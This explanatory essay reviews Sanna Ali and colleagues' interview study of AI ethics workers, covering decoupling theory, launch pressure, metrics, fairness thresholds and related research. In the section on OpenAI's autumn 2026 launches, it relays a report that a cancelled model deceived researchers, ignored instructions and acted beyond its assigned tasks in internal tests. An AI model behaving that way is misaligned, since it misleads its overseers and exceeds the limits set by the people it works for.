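# Sanna J. Ali and co-authors on why AI ethics work stalls inside technology companies

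## The study and the theory behind it

Many technology companies publish principles for artificial intelligence (AI), promising that their products will be fair, transparent and accountable. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, notes that these principles are surprisingly similar across institutions and countries. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when an employee tries to apply such principles. They interviewed ethics workers, whose job is to bring concerns such as fairness, transparency and harm prevention into AI products, and found that the work often stalls. The workers lacked authority and resources, and launch schedules, performance metrics and frequent reorganizations hindered them. As a result, individual employees carried the risk of speaking up.

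Sanna J. Ali, the lead author, received a doctorate in communication from Stanford University in 2023. According to *Sanna Ali*, a Stanford Cyber Policy Center staff biography, she had previously done user experience research at Meta, Amazon and Pinterest, and later worked on AI policy as an analyst at the center and at the Stanford RegLab.

The paper is part of Ali's dissertation, *Relational work, post-bureaucracy, and inequality in Silicon Valley* (2023). Relational work is the effort employees put into building and maintaining the relationships that the rest of their job depends on. Ali studied it in "post-bureaucratic" workplaces, where formal rules and ranks matter less than personal influence. Her two cases were AI ethics and WeWork, a company that rents out shared offices, where she looked at the emotional labor of "culture workers". She also argued that companies' search for legitimacy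 makes their AI ethics programs resemble one another, and that this limits what the companies do about ethics.

Ali's three co-authors were Angèle Christin, a Stanford communication scholar who supervised the dissertation; Riitta Katila, a Stanford professor of management science and engineering; and Andrew Smart, a researcher at Google. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) supported the project with a seed grant.

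### Interviews and sample

In 2022 the team spent about 40 hours observing public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They then listed 85 professionals to interview, chosen to vary in position, social background and type of company. They found others through interviewees' referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations. In all they contacted more than 150 people, and 25 gave interviews.

Ali conducted every interview herself by video, and each lasted 30 to 70 minutes. She recorded 21 and took detailed notes on the other four, because those participants thought being recorded was too risky for their position. The authors changed the names of the people and the companies.

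Participants worked at technology and consulting firms with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand staff. Some were on dedicated responsible AI teams, others on "trust and safety" or civic integrity teams. Their titles included researcher, engineer and program manager. All but one held a graduate degree. Sixty percent identified as men and about half as white; the others were Asian or Pacific Islander, South Asian, Middle Eastern and Black. Most were between their late twenties and mid-forties.

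Four of the 25 people in the study worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. Ali included them to get the views of people who deal with ethics workers. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article based on a conversation with Ali, distinguishes the two groups and puts the number with experience of responsible AI work at 21. In their December 2023 policy brief, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, Ali, Christin and colleagues call all 25 "AI ethics practitioners", which slightly overstates the number.

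The team used abductive analysis, in which a researcher moves back and forth between the material and theory. She looks for patterns, asks which theory would make them unsurprising, and then rereads the material with that theory in mind. Deductive research, by contrast, starts from a theory and tests a prediction, while inductive research builds a general claim from observations. Ali's questions about tools, working relationships and organizational structure were fairly open. The team first read the answers for structural problems, then reread them using a theory of organizations. They also noted when participants were describing their own experience and when they were generalizing about the industry, as many of these highly educated people tended to do.

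Stanford HAI describes a slightly different sequence, in which Ali hypothesized from earlier research that companies' principles would have little influence on their product teams, and many of her predictions "panned out". A researcher can have a hunch and still ask open questions. But the authors chose their theory partly because it fit these interviews, so the interviews are not an independent test of it.

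A sample like this can show how something happens. An ethics worker who describes a failed request for more time can say who refused, what reason they gave and what she lost by asking. The sample cannot reliably show how often such refusals occur, because Ali did not choose her participants at random and some came through referrals. The authors do not give the number of companies involved, so several stories may concern the same employer. Ali also told participants that she was interested in "organizational barriers and challenges", which invites people to talk about barriers.

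Showing cause would require comparing, for instance, companies that reorganize often with companies that rarely do. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) raises a wider problem of the same kind. Research on responsible AI has concentrated on technology companies, where commercial incentives, weak authority and the suppression of staff concerns are all plausible reasons for a gap between promise and practice. Without studying hospitals, public agencies or other organizations that do not depend on product sales, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the profit motive.

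Refusals may have shaped the results too. Many of the people Ali approached declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy, and some gave no reason. At most one in six of those contacted took part. Those who didn't could include people who know of the worst cases, since they have the most to lose by talking. They could equally include contented employees who saw no point in an interview about obstacles, which would leave frustrated employees overrepresented in the sample. The study doesn't establish which effect was larger.

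The authors also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies to ask about responsible AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. Six replies from acquaintances are very weak evidence, and the authors left the matter to future research. Still, interviews with ethics workers alone would probably miss this sort of isolation, because ethics workers mostly describe the teams they managed to reach.

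### Two kinds of decoupling

Ali and her co-authors applied neo-institutionalism, a school of organizational sociology. Its adherents hold that organizations need legitimacy as well as efficiency. Under outside pressure, an organization may set up policies and offices that satisfy its critics while the daily work goes on much as before. This gap between stated policy, daily practice and results is called decoupling.

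Ali and colleagues illustrate it with a school. A principal introduces a formal structure to improve education but is seldom in the classroom, and the teachers may not follow it. Even if they do, the school may play down measures of achievement, and then nobody learns whether the new practice works.

The school can fail at two points, which Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell named in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). Policy-practice decoupling occurs when people ignore the rule, and means-ends decoupling occurs when they follow it but it does not produce the intended result. Bromley and Powell argued that researchers had overlooked means-ends decoupling, although it was more widespread and did more damage. Organizations that try to monitor activities with unclear effects become more complex internally, reform themselves repeatedly, and often divert resources from their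 core goals.

A hypothetical fairness review shows the difference. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before launch, each product team must measure how often the software rejects qualified women and qualified men, and the two rates may differ by no more than two percentage points. If a team launches without measuring them, or fills in the form from memory a month later, that is policy-practice decoupling. Now suppose the team follows the rule, finds that the software rejects 8% of qualified women and 9% of qualified men, and launches. The software also rejects 30% of qualified applicants over 55, a small group that the form does not cover. The team has complied but the product is still unfair, which is means-ends decoupling. Stricter enforcement would have caught the team that skipped the review, but it would not help the older applicants, who need a different review.

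Real cases can be harder to classify. Suppose the team runs the review two days before launch, finds a difference of six points and launches anyway. If the policy requires products to pass the review, the team has broken it. But if teams only have to carry out a review, the team has followed the policy, and the means have failed to serve the end. A published principle such as "we avoid unfair bias" is too vague to determine which of these has happened.

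Fixing one kind of decoupling can also worsen the other. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, argued this about voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on certified fish and timber. In "opaque" fields, outsiders have trouble seeing what firms do, tracing what causes what, and measuring results. Standard-setters in these fields tend to write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives so that firms actually comply. But rigid rules leave firms little room to deal with complicated causes and local differences. At the invented company, a bonus for every passed review would end skipped reviews, but it would also reward teams for tuning the software to the two-point limit and looking no further. Wijen's argument is conceptual and does not concern AI, but fairness in AI products is opaque in much the same way.

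Ali and her co-authors called AI ethics "a good candidate" for means-ends decoupling, for reasons they took from Bromley and Powell. Where the public demands transparency, outsiders consider it a moral failure for a company to ignore its own policy, so the company has reason to put the policy at least partly into practice. The results of ethics work are hard to measure, and its advocates inside the company are promoting a cause that began outside. The company also faces conflicting expectations, because its core task is to release new products while its critics ask for fairness and justice.

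The interviews only partly support this. A few participants described mandatory impact assessments at the start of product development, with a committee to review sensitive uses. Most alluded to a lack of formal process, or contrasted AI ethics with privacy and security, where checks were routine. A company that promises fairness but requires no fairness review has a gap between policy and practice, before any question of means and ends comes up. In their policy brief, Ali and colleagues themselves describe a "stark gap between company policy and practice".

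Means-ends decoupling is easier to recognize in a later study. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. Many had made release procedures, documentation and reusable tools a normal part of the work, but these practices remained poorly connected to changes in the products. Companies may have partly closed the gap between policy and practice as their programs matured, while the gap between practice and outcomes remained, but two separate sets of interviews cannot establish a trend.

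### Ethics entrepreneurs

When a company gives ethics workers a task without the formal power to carry it out, they have to try to change the company through persuasion and alliances. Ali and colleagues call these workers ethics entrepreneurs. Silicon Valley firms suit this way of working and also make it necessary, because their flat structures favor dialogue and influence over rank.

A participant the authors call Dave worked in trust and safety. Before presenting results to a product team, he would find out whose personality had influence there. The team's manager and an engineer who knew the group helped him work out who needed to attend. Other participants focused on teams that cared about the subject and sometimes gave up on those that did not, so the same problem could be fixed in one product but not in another.

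The term is adapted from the sociologist Paul DiMaggio's concept of the "institutional entrepreneur". In 1988 he described organized actors with sufficient resources who create new institutions to realize interests they value. Such actors first have to convince others that the organization is failing in some respect, and then that their remedy is the right one. Ethics workers try to do both, but unlike DiMaggio's entrepreneurs, who have resources, Ali's lack organizational support almost by definition. If DiMaggio's account is right, that is a reason to expect them to win individual cases more often than they change the rules.

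### Ethics washing and corporate logics

Critics often describe corporate AI principles as "ethics washing", by analogy with the "greenwashing" of polluting products. Ali and her co-authors quote a definition based on motives, in which a company is ethics washing when it fabricates or exaggerates its interest in fair AI. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* leaves motives out and distinguishes ethics washing from genuine action by the failure to turn principles into regular practice. Defined this way, ethics washing is nearly the same as policy-practice decoupling. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, cites a related warning from other scholars that a published ethics statement can take the place of substantive accountability.

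Ali and colleagues consider the charge of ethics washing too simple. Their participants did get some products changed, which a pure facade would not explain, and decoupling can arise even in a company where everyone means well. People on product teams were mostly agreeable. But Ali and colleagues also suggest that the lack of support from leaders may mean the role was designed to be symbolic. Interviews with ethics workers cannot settle whether it was, since that depends on what executives intended.

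*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) had already looked beyond motives to explain the difficulties of ethics work. The researchers interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. Most were "ethics owners", staff formally responsible for ethics across their organization. The researchers traced their difficulties to three beliefs, which they called the industry's logics. Meritocracy is the belief that success proves ability, so talented engineers are fit to judge ethical questions as well as technical ones. Technological solutionism is the belief that social problems are technical ones that the right tool or checklist will solve. Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market determines what is worth doing, so ethics measures must not reduce profits. Ethics owners worked within these beliefs while trying to answer critics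 who rejected them.

Metcalf and his co-authors feared that companies would narrow the scope of ethics work. A company might complete a checklist and consider ethics done. It might also copy its competitors' visible gestures, while nobody learned from the harmful products that other firms had quietly decided not to launch. According to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), Moss added at a seminar that many of technology's most intractable social effects come from products that work exactly as intended.

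Ali and her co-authors accepted this account and looked for the concrete roadblocks that go with the abstract logics. But the two studies overlap. An ethics owner in the 2019 study complained that companies reward staff for revenue, launches and clicks, and Ali later heard something similar. The studies disagree more about remedies. Metcalf and colleagues asked whether the industry can be ethical at all without questioning its core beliefs, and on their view an ethics team with more power might just apply those beliefs more efficiently. Ali told Stanford HAI that companies were unlikely to give up frequent product releases, and she asked for changes they could make anyway: rewards for product teams that take ethics seriously, reviews at the start of development, and authority for ethics workers to require fixes before a release.

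## Launch schedules and the lack of authority to delay them

Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly friendly but resisted recommendations that threatened a launch date. In the researchers' account, a company's leaders set launch dates and reward the people who meet them. Product managers set a team's priorities and schedule, bring together its resources, and decide how to use the time and money available before the launch. Ethics workers cannot compel leaders or product managers to do anything. Product teams also tend to consult ethics workers late, often after engineers have trained the model. By then a serious fix would mean missing the launch date, so the team tends to drop it.

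The argument depends on ethics workers both arriving late and lacking power. A worker with no power might still get a serious fix made if she arrived early enough for it to be easy, and a late review would do less damage if the reviewer could delay the launch.

### Leaders and launch dates

According to Ali and her co-authors, leaders set launch timelines to release new products often and beat investors' expectations. Official company values also encourage speed. Meta told its staff to "move fast" and Amazon asked for a "bias for action". Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, found product teams open to her suggestions, but they might still tell her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

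Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker at another large company, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch. People at the top had no incentive to help the team "make waves". Ali told Stanford HAI that ethics teams sometimes asked to delay a launch to fix a problem, and the manager in charge refused. She thought one person with more authority speaking up would be enough, but all the incentives favored launching immediately.

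Siva, a director at a large technology company who did not work in ethics, bristled when Ali asked whether he had ever consulted the company's fairness team. He said that he had never needed to, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. He added that each team had its own standards and that the company reviewed launches. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to a launch or after one, because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticized his company, and his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

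Ali and her co-authors present this interview as direct evidence of missing support. Siva was right about scale, though, because a few specialists cannot examine everything that a company with tens of thousands of employees releases. Somebody has to choose which products they look at, and in his account the product teams do.

### Authority and resources

Participants often spoke of "buy-in", meaning leaders' active support through money, staff, time and authority. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, pointed out that some buy-in must exist or the company would never have formed an ethics team. She wanted more of it in the form of time and people for tasks such as labeling data, required reviews early in development, and authority to order changes before a launch.

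John, who dealt with compliance staff, gave examples of a shortage of resources. A team that discovers a flaw in its dataset may not have the money to collect a new one or relabel the old one, and nobody may have time to evaluate the product's fairness. When the company had set nothing aside, ethics workers sometimes asked the product team to pay from its own project budget, so that team stood to lose money as well as time.

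An ethics team needs both the resources to find problems and the authority to delay a launch, and more of one doesn't make up for lacking the other. For example, a team with 20 researchers and its own data budget might show that a speech recognition product fails for people with certain accents, and the product manager might launch it anyway. At another company, a single reviewer might have to sign off on every launch. She could stop the product, but she has no staff to test it, so she approves it without learning that it fails for those speakers.

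Ali's interviewees generally said they had too little of both. She emphasizes authority more in her recommendations, because an ethics worker who approaches a product team as an equal "can simply be ignored".

Sienna, a social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies, said that neither the law nor research offered a clear standard of fairness, which made it hard to argue that the company had to take any particular step. Even a reviewer with the authority to require a fix would still need to work out what to change.

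Ali and her co-authors also cite a survey of algorithm auditors, 80% of whom had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That suggests the problem extends beyond in-house ethics teams. But the figure doesn't measure how often recommendations are ignored, since an auditor whose clients adopted 19 recommendations and rejected one would count among the 80%.

### Late reviews

Participants had good experiences when a product team consulted them while it was still working out the idea. Their suggestions could then shape the product. More often the team came to them with a trained model shortly before release, and everyone scrambled to make corrections, if any were feasible.

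Problems take more work to fix the later they are found. Suppose an ethics worker notices during planning that a company's training data contains very few older people. The team can look for better data before it builds anything. If she notices after training, the team has to find the data, retrain the model and repeat its tests, and it may have to change other features that rely on the model. That extra work could delay the launch.

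Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought early engagement would prevent most of product teams' anger about delays. He wanted to know why a team had ended up at ethics review "so late in the game". Ali and her co-authors suggest that companies keep product development and ethics apart because the two follow different logics. A simpler reason may also be that nobody required the team to come sooner. Some teams may not have known where to go, since five of six product managers told the researchers that they had never heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

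Ethics workers found ways to work around their weak position. Some built automated tools that product teams could use with little effort. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Her approach works well when a fairer product is also a better one, as with speech recognition that understands more accents, but is less useful when a fix would delay the launch without improving anything customers notice.

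Starting early doesn't settle every conflict either. Several participants described a case in which the right solution was to leave AI out of a feature. An early review could reach that conclusion before the company had spent much money, but the ethics worker would still have to ask a product manager to give up the feature. In their policy brief, Ali and colleagues say that companies' eagerness for new AI features can make it hard or even impossible for an ethics worker to suggest this.

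### How product managers see their role

Ali's interviewees saw product managers as the people who controlled a team's time and resources. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Genevieve Smith, Natalia Luka and five colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, 80% of them in the technology industry, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. Earlier research, including Ali's, had portrayed product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethical concern will affect a product. The product managers described themselves instead as guardrails who upheld standards that leaders had set and left the hard decisions to people above them or to specialists.

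Peter, an interviewee, said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved a product because so many teams handled it before it went to market. Jae described the pressure to launch much as Ali's participants did. Promotions depended on shipping products, so stopping a launch without telling people how to proceed could hold back their careers.

In the survey, 77% of respondents said they or their team had struggled with a lack of clarity about what responsible use of generative AI looks like. Forty-six percent reported a lack of resources or tools, 39% a lack of training and 37% a lack of incentives. Only 17% reported a lack of support, which Ali's participants had described as their main problem. But an ethics worker needs support to change other people's products, while a product manager who is not trying to change anything may never notice that it is missing.

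These percentages are approximate at best. Besides the 77%, 27% of respondents said they had faced none of the listed challenges, so the two figures add up to more than 100%. Either at least a dozen people chose both answers or one of the figures is wrong.

Respondents mostly took steps that one person could take without delaying a product. Forty-seven percent took measures to protect data privacy. A quarter audited their generative AI tools, and 14% did adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

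### What the odds ratios mean

The researchers then used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several conditions at once, to test whether people whose companies had certain features were more likely to report each practice. They accounted for company size and industry. The odds ratios for leaders' commitment to responsible AI ranged from 1.94 to 4.42 depending on the practice. The odds ratios for a company policy on generative AI ranged from 2.20 for audits to 14.44 for adversarial testing.

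An odds ratio multiplies the odds of an event, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. It does not multiply the probability itself, so the paper is wrong to describe the largest of these figures as making a practice about 14 times more likely.

If 10% of product managers at companies without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds of doing it are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of about 1.60 at otherwise similar companies with a policy. Dividing those odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 1.60 / 2.60, or about 62%, which is roughly six times the original 10%. The calculation uses odds because multiplying 10% directly by 14.44 would give 144%, which is impossible.

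The two measures are closer for rarer events. Only 14% of all respondents did adversarial testing, so the real baseline was probably below 10% and the real multiple between six and 14. The estimate is also likely to be imprecise, because only about 43 people reported such testing.

The association may not be causal. The same person reported both the company's policy and the practice, and the researchers did not observe anyone at work. Someone who does adversarial testing is more likely to know that a policy exists, and a company careful enough to write a policy might have tested its systems without one.

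The respondents also do not closely resemble the product managers in Ali's account. Only a fifth worked in information technology, while 16% were in manufacturing and 12% in retail. About half called themselves product managers, and many of the rest worked in marketing, design or engineering. The questions concerned the use of generative AI tools, which could mean writing emails with a chatbot. Most importantly, the eight practices in the regression did not include delaying a launch. The researchers name delay as an example of an action that needs the organization's support, but their survey did not measure it. Google funded the study, and a large technology company circulated the interview invitation with an assurance that it would not see the data.

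The interviews bear more directly on Ali's argument. They show how much power product managers think they have, which may differ from how much they actually have. Product managers have a reason to place responsibility higher up. The more personal risk a decision carries, the more tempting it is to leave it to someone else, which the researchers call a moral hazard. Nobody may be making the decision if engineers think product managers make it and product managers think executives do.

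Both accounts could be accurate, since a product manager may be able to give an ethics worker two weeks of an engineer's time but be unable to move the launch date. Ali and her co-authors already say that leaders set the timelines, so they would need to revise their argument only slightly, to say that product managers control time and money within limits that leaders set. Ethics workers spend much of their effort persuading product managers, which can win fixes that fit the schedule, but a fix that would delay the launch needs approval from someone more senior. Nothing in the later study suggests that ethics workers have gained the power to insist on either kind of fix.

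### Early review, authority and fines

Ali favors formalizing ethics work, so that it is a required step with set rules and reviewers rather than voluntary. A few companies already required impact assessments and committee review of sensitive uses. Ali described such a process to Stanford HAI. Early in an idea's development, the product team completes the assessment and the ethics team reviews it. If the product has a sensitive use, such as informing decisions about bail or sentencing, the two teams examine whether it could treat some demographic groups unfairly. If it could, the ethics team takes part throughout development.

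Such a process addresses the problem of lateness by putting the assessment at the start. It also addresses Siva's objection about scale by directing specialists to the products most likely to do serious harm. But the product team fills in the form, and Ali warned that the process could become a box-checking exercise. A team might complete the steps it was willing to take and ignore those that required deep thought about the ethical issues.

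Her interviewees had mixed feelings about checklists for a similar reason. They thought a checklist could alert expert reviewers, who would then have a longer conversation with the team, but they did not expect it to change a product by itself. If so, a checklist's value depends on its reviewers, and a company that introduces one without hiring any gains little. Ali and her co-authors note that even privacy and security, which many participants took as their model, still rely on individual employees to champion them within software teams.

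An early assessment does not help when the product team rejects its findings, so Ali wants ethics workers to have the authority to require fixes before a release. But only a company's leaders can grant this authority, and in her account they have little reason to want launches delayed. They could also withdraw the authority, or overrule a decision when an important launch was at stake.

Participants agreed that regulation would make leaders take responsible AI seriously, especially if companies faced financial penalties. A legal standard would also help with the uncertainty that Sienna described, because ethics workers would know what to ask for. A fine's effect depends on its size. If launching on time earns a company $50 million and the expected fine is $1 million, the company still has a financial reason to launch on time.

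Participants also worried that uniform rules could make things worse, for example by requiring every platform to collect demographic information about its users. In their policy brief, Ali and colleagues add that fixed numerical thresholds for fairness may not suit every application. Regulators can most easily punish a company for breaking a definite rule, but definite rules encourage the box-checking that Ali fears. One compromise would be to fine companies for skipping a review, or for launching before resolving the problems reviewers found, and to let the reviewers decide what counts as fair. Companies would then have a strong interest in choosing lenient reviewers, so the regulator would need some say in choosing them.

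### OpenAI's launches in autumn 2026

A dispute over the pace of launches at OpenAI became public in October 2026. David Robinson had led transparency work on the AI laboratory's safety team, whereas Ali's interviewees mostly worked on fairness and harm prevention at large technology and consulting firms. In an essay for *The Atlantic* explaining his resignation, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its procedure for managing severe risks.

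Robinson objected to OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power, including "careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Like Sam, he did not blame hostile colleagues. *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes him as saying that his colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices. But OpenAI already had a written framework and safety reports, which many of Ali's participants lacked. If Robinson is right, a company can have formal procedures and still leave too little time for the work.

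An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. On September 28, five days before the essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch outright. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had launched three other models in September.

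The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch over some safety problems. Ali's interviewees lacked the authority to stop a launch that executives wanted, and the cancellation does not show that OpenAI's safety staff have it. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would also have bothered paying customers, who don't want a model that ignores instructions and deceives them. Leaders have less commercial reason to cancel a launch when the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as a defendant whom a sentencing tool rates unfairly.

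## Metrics that leave ethics out

Technology companies judge their product teams by metrics as well as launch dates. Many have a North Star metric, the main measure of a company's or team's success, such as monthly users or revenue. Each team then has smaller metrics, often with a quarterly goal. Dave, the participant who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that people's jobs depend on these numbers. However much they want to do good work, he said, "quarterly goals will get in the way".

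Suppose a video platform's North Star metric is monthly users. The recommendations team might have a quarterly goal of getting 2% more people to return each week, and a manager might consider an engineer's share of that increase when deciding whether to promote her. If she spends a month reducing harassment of some users, the number of returning users may stay the same or even fall, in which case her record won't show that her work helped people.

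Ali and colleagues partly inferred the link between metrics and promotions. They reasoned that managers were likely to evaluate people by their contribution to the North Star metric, because it gave everyone a common goal. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, 2020), an earlier study based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019, offers some direct support. Eleven interviewees volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many of the team's volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations.

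Ali and her co-authors claim that product teams assume ethics fixes will worsen their metrics, that ethics workers have to justify those fixes with metrics, and that ethics is hard to measure. Each claim could be true without the others, and each problem needs a different remedy. A trial can correct a false assumption about a fix, but only managers can relax the demand for numerical proof, and neither step would settle what "fair" means.

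### The fear of a worse model

Some product teams assumed that any fairness fix would "degrade" their model by making it less accurate, or would cost them revenue. Ethics workers spent time reassuring them in advance. Dave often heard the worry about accuracy but did not find that the suggested changes made models worse in practice. Rakova similarly found that "ill-informed performance trade-offs" dominated many organizations' discussions of responsible AI.

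Dave's report is one person's recollection, and he had reason to think well of his own field's suggestions. But it is plausible, because if a model makes most of its mistakes on one group of people, correcting those mistakes can raise its overall accuracy.

Some fixes do lower other metrics, because they work by making people use a product less. If a messaging platform limits how often users can forward a message, to slow the spread of rumors, users will probably forward fewer messages. The team's fear is then accurate, and the company has to decide whether slowing rumors is worth the drop in use.

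### Proof that a fix will pay for itself

James faced that kind of decision as a doctoral student, during a three-month internship at a large technology company whose business depended on engagement, or how much people use a platform. He was measuring the merits of adding friction to its AI products to deliberately slow users down. To persuade the company, his team had to show that it would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by adding friction. James compared this to "predicting the future", and he didn't think he saw any evidence that concrete while he was there. The company's data systems were also poorly suited to finding such evidence. Without proof, the company kept pursuing engagement.

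In an invented example, a fix costs a company $2 million in lost advertising and prevents a scandal that would otherwise have a 10% chance of happening and would cost $50 million. The expected saving is $5 million (0.10 × $50 million), so the fix is worth $3 million on average after its cost. But it will probably lose money, because there is a 90% chance that no scandal would have happened anyway. A manager who insists on proof that the fix will save money will therefore reject it. Rejecting ten such fixes would save $20 million but lead, on average, to one $50 million scandal.

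Experience may not help the ethics worker much. If the company launched 20 similar products without the fix, each with a 10% chance of causing a scandal, there would still be a 12% chance (0.9^20) that none of them did.

A manager can fairly ask for evidence that the chance of a scandal is above 4%. Below that, the $2 million fix costs more than it saves on average by preventing a $50 million scandal. An ethics worker who says the chance is 10% may be guessing, and if it is really 2%, the company loses $1 million on average by making the fix. Evidence that the chance is above 4% is much easier to provide than proof that the fix will save money.

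In their policy brief, Ali and colleagues write that fixes that might lower engagement or model performance need "irrefutable quantitative evidence". The published evidence for a standard this strict comes mostly from James. New products do not always have to meet it. A consultant told the researchers that investors fund many products on "some sort of speculative reward". The consultant said that a company given $500 million in venture capital for better advertising will build something that promises better ads, "whether it does or not".

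James's comparison also includes only the company's money. If $40 million of the $50 million harm falls on people who cannot recover it from the company, the expected saving drops to $1 million, which is less than the fix costs. An executive who understood probability would still reject the fix on financial grounds. The case for the fix then depends on the harm to other people, which the company's revenue figures don't include.

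### Why 80% does not settle fairness

One participant recommended fairness toolkits, software that checks how a model performs for different demographic groups. The engineers asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no clear answer.

The 80% probably comes from American employment regulation. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally suspect discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. But Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the rule doesn't determine whether an employer has broken the law. Courts gave more weight to tests of statistical significance, and an employer could defend a disparity as a business necessity. Even so, six of the seven toolkits that Watkins and her colleagues examined suggested an 80% threshold, in some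 cases for uses outside employment. The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, and one data scientist who found no threshold there took 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

A small example shows what the ratio can miss. A company uses software to choose which job applicants to interview from two groups of 100, each with 50 qualified people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants picked | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
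| Unqualified applicants picked | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| All applicants picked | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 |

The selection rates are 50% and 42%, so the ratio is 42 / 50, or 84%. The software passes if the threshold is 80% and fails if it is 85%. But it turns away 10% of the qualified people in group A and 40% of those in group B, a difference the ratio doesn't measure. If the company chose 85%, its engineers could make the software pass by having it pick one more unqualified person from group B, which would raise the ratio to 86% without helping any qualified applicant.

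Software with equal error rates can also fail the test. If only 30 of the 100 people in group B are qualified, and the software picks 90% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups, it picks 50 people from group A and 34 from group B, a ratio of 68%. Someone has to decide which comparison matters for this product, and whether the company's definition of "qualified" is fair.

Engineers often lack the training to decide this. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) report that users of fairness toolkits often don't understand the difference between measures of selection rates and measures of errors. In one of the studies, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some and used them to justify the model.

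Harms that don't involve selecting anyone are even harder to measure. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 people who check chatbots and similar systems for output that demeans or ignores social groups. One had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its samples merely contained words about gender. This participant said that even after running a test, "you end up with a number" and have to decide when it becomes a problem. Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms that they had no clear way to fix. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who had trouble with such tests. They emailed 73 practitioners they did not know and got one interview.

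### Ethics metrics and bonuses

If careers depend on metrics, a company could make ethics one of them. Somebody once advised Dave to get the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric related to ethics or fairness, which Dave thought "would have just changed everything". Product teams would then have their own reason to fix ethical problems. Ali told Stanford HAI that other interviewees suggested "ethics champion" bonuses, which a team would earn by making a product less biased or by cancelling one with a serious problem.

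Some companies already reward part of this work. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which good documentation of how a model performs counted towards some practitioners' performance targets. This kept people doing a laborious task that earlier practitioners had mostly done on their own initiative. But a team can write excellent documentation for an unfair product, and practitioners in other studies feared that documentation would become a compliance exercise.

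Bonuses for reducing bias could reward careless teams over careful ones, because a team that built a fair product from the start would have little bias left to remove. A bonus for cancelling a product with a serious problem depends less on a fairness score, because managers can judge the problem without one. But they would have to pay people for giving up revenue.

Measurement also takes time from other work. Several ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that they were busy defining fairness metrics because the company rewarded work based on metrics. The researchers thought ethics workers might do more good by spending that time on practices likely to help. They have a point when the remedy is already clear. For example, a team that knows its speech recognition software was trained on too few older voices can collect more recordings of older people without first agreeing on a definition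 of fairness.

The team will still want to compare error rates afterwards to see whether the new recordings helped. This comparison is easier to defend than a single ethics score for a whole company, which would have to combine many products and could hide one group's loss behind another's gain.

### Legal thresholds and demographic data

A government could set the target instead, but the policy brief warns about fixed thresholds, a point for which Ali and colleagues cite Watkins's article. In the hiring example, a legal minimum of 85% would give the company a reason to interview one more unqualified person from group B while still rejecting 40% of the group's qualified applicants.

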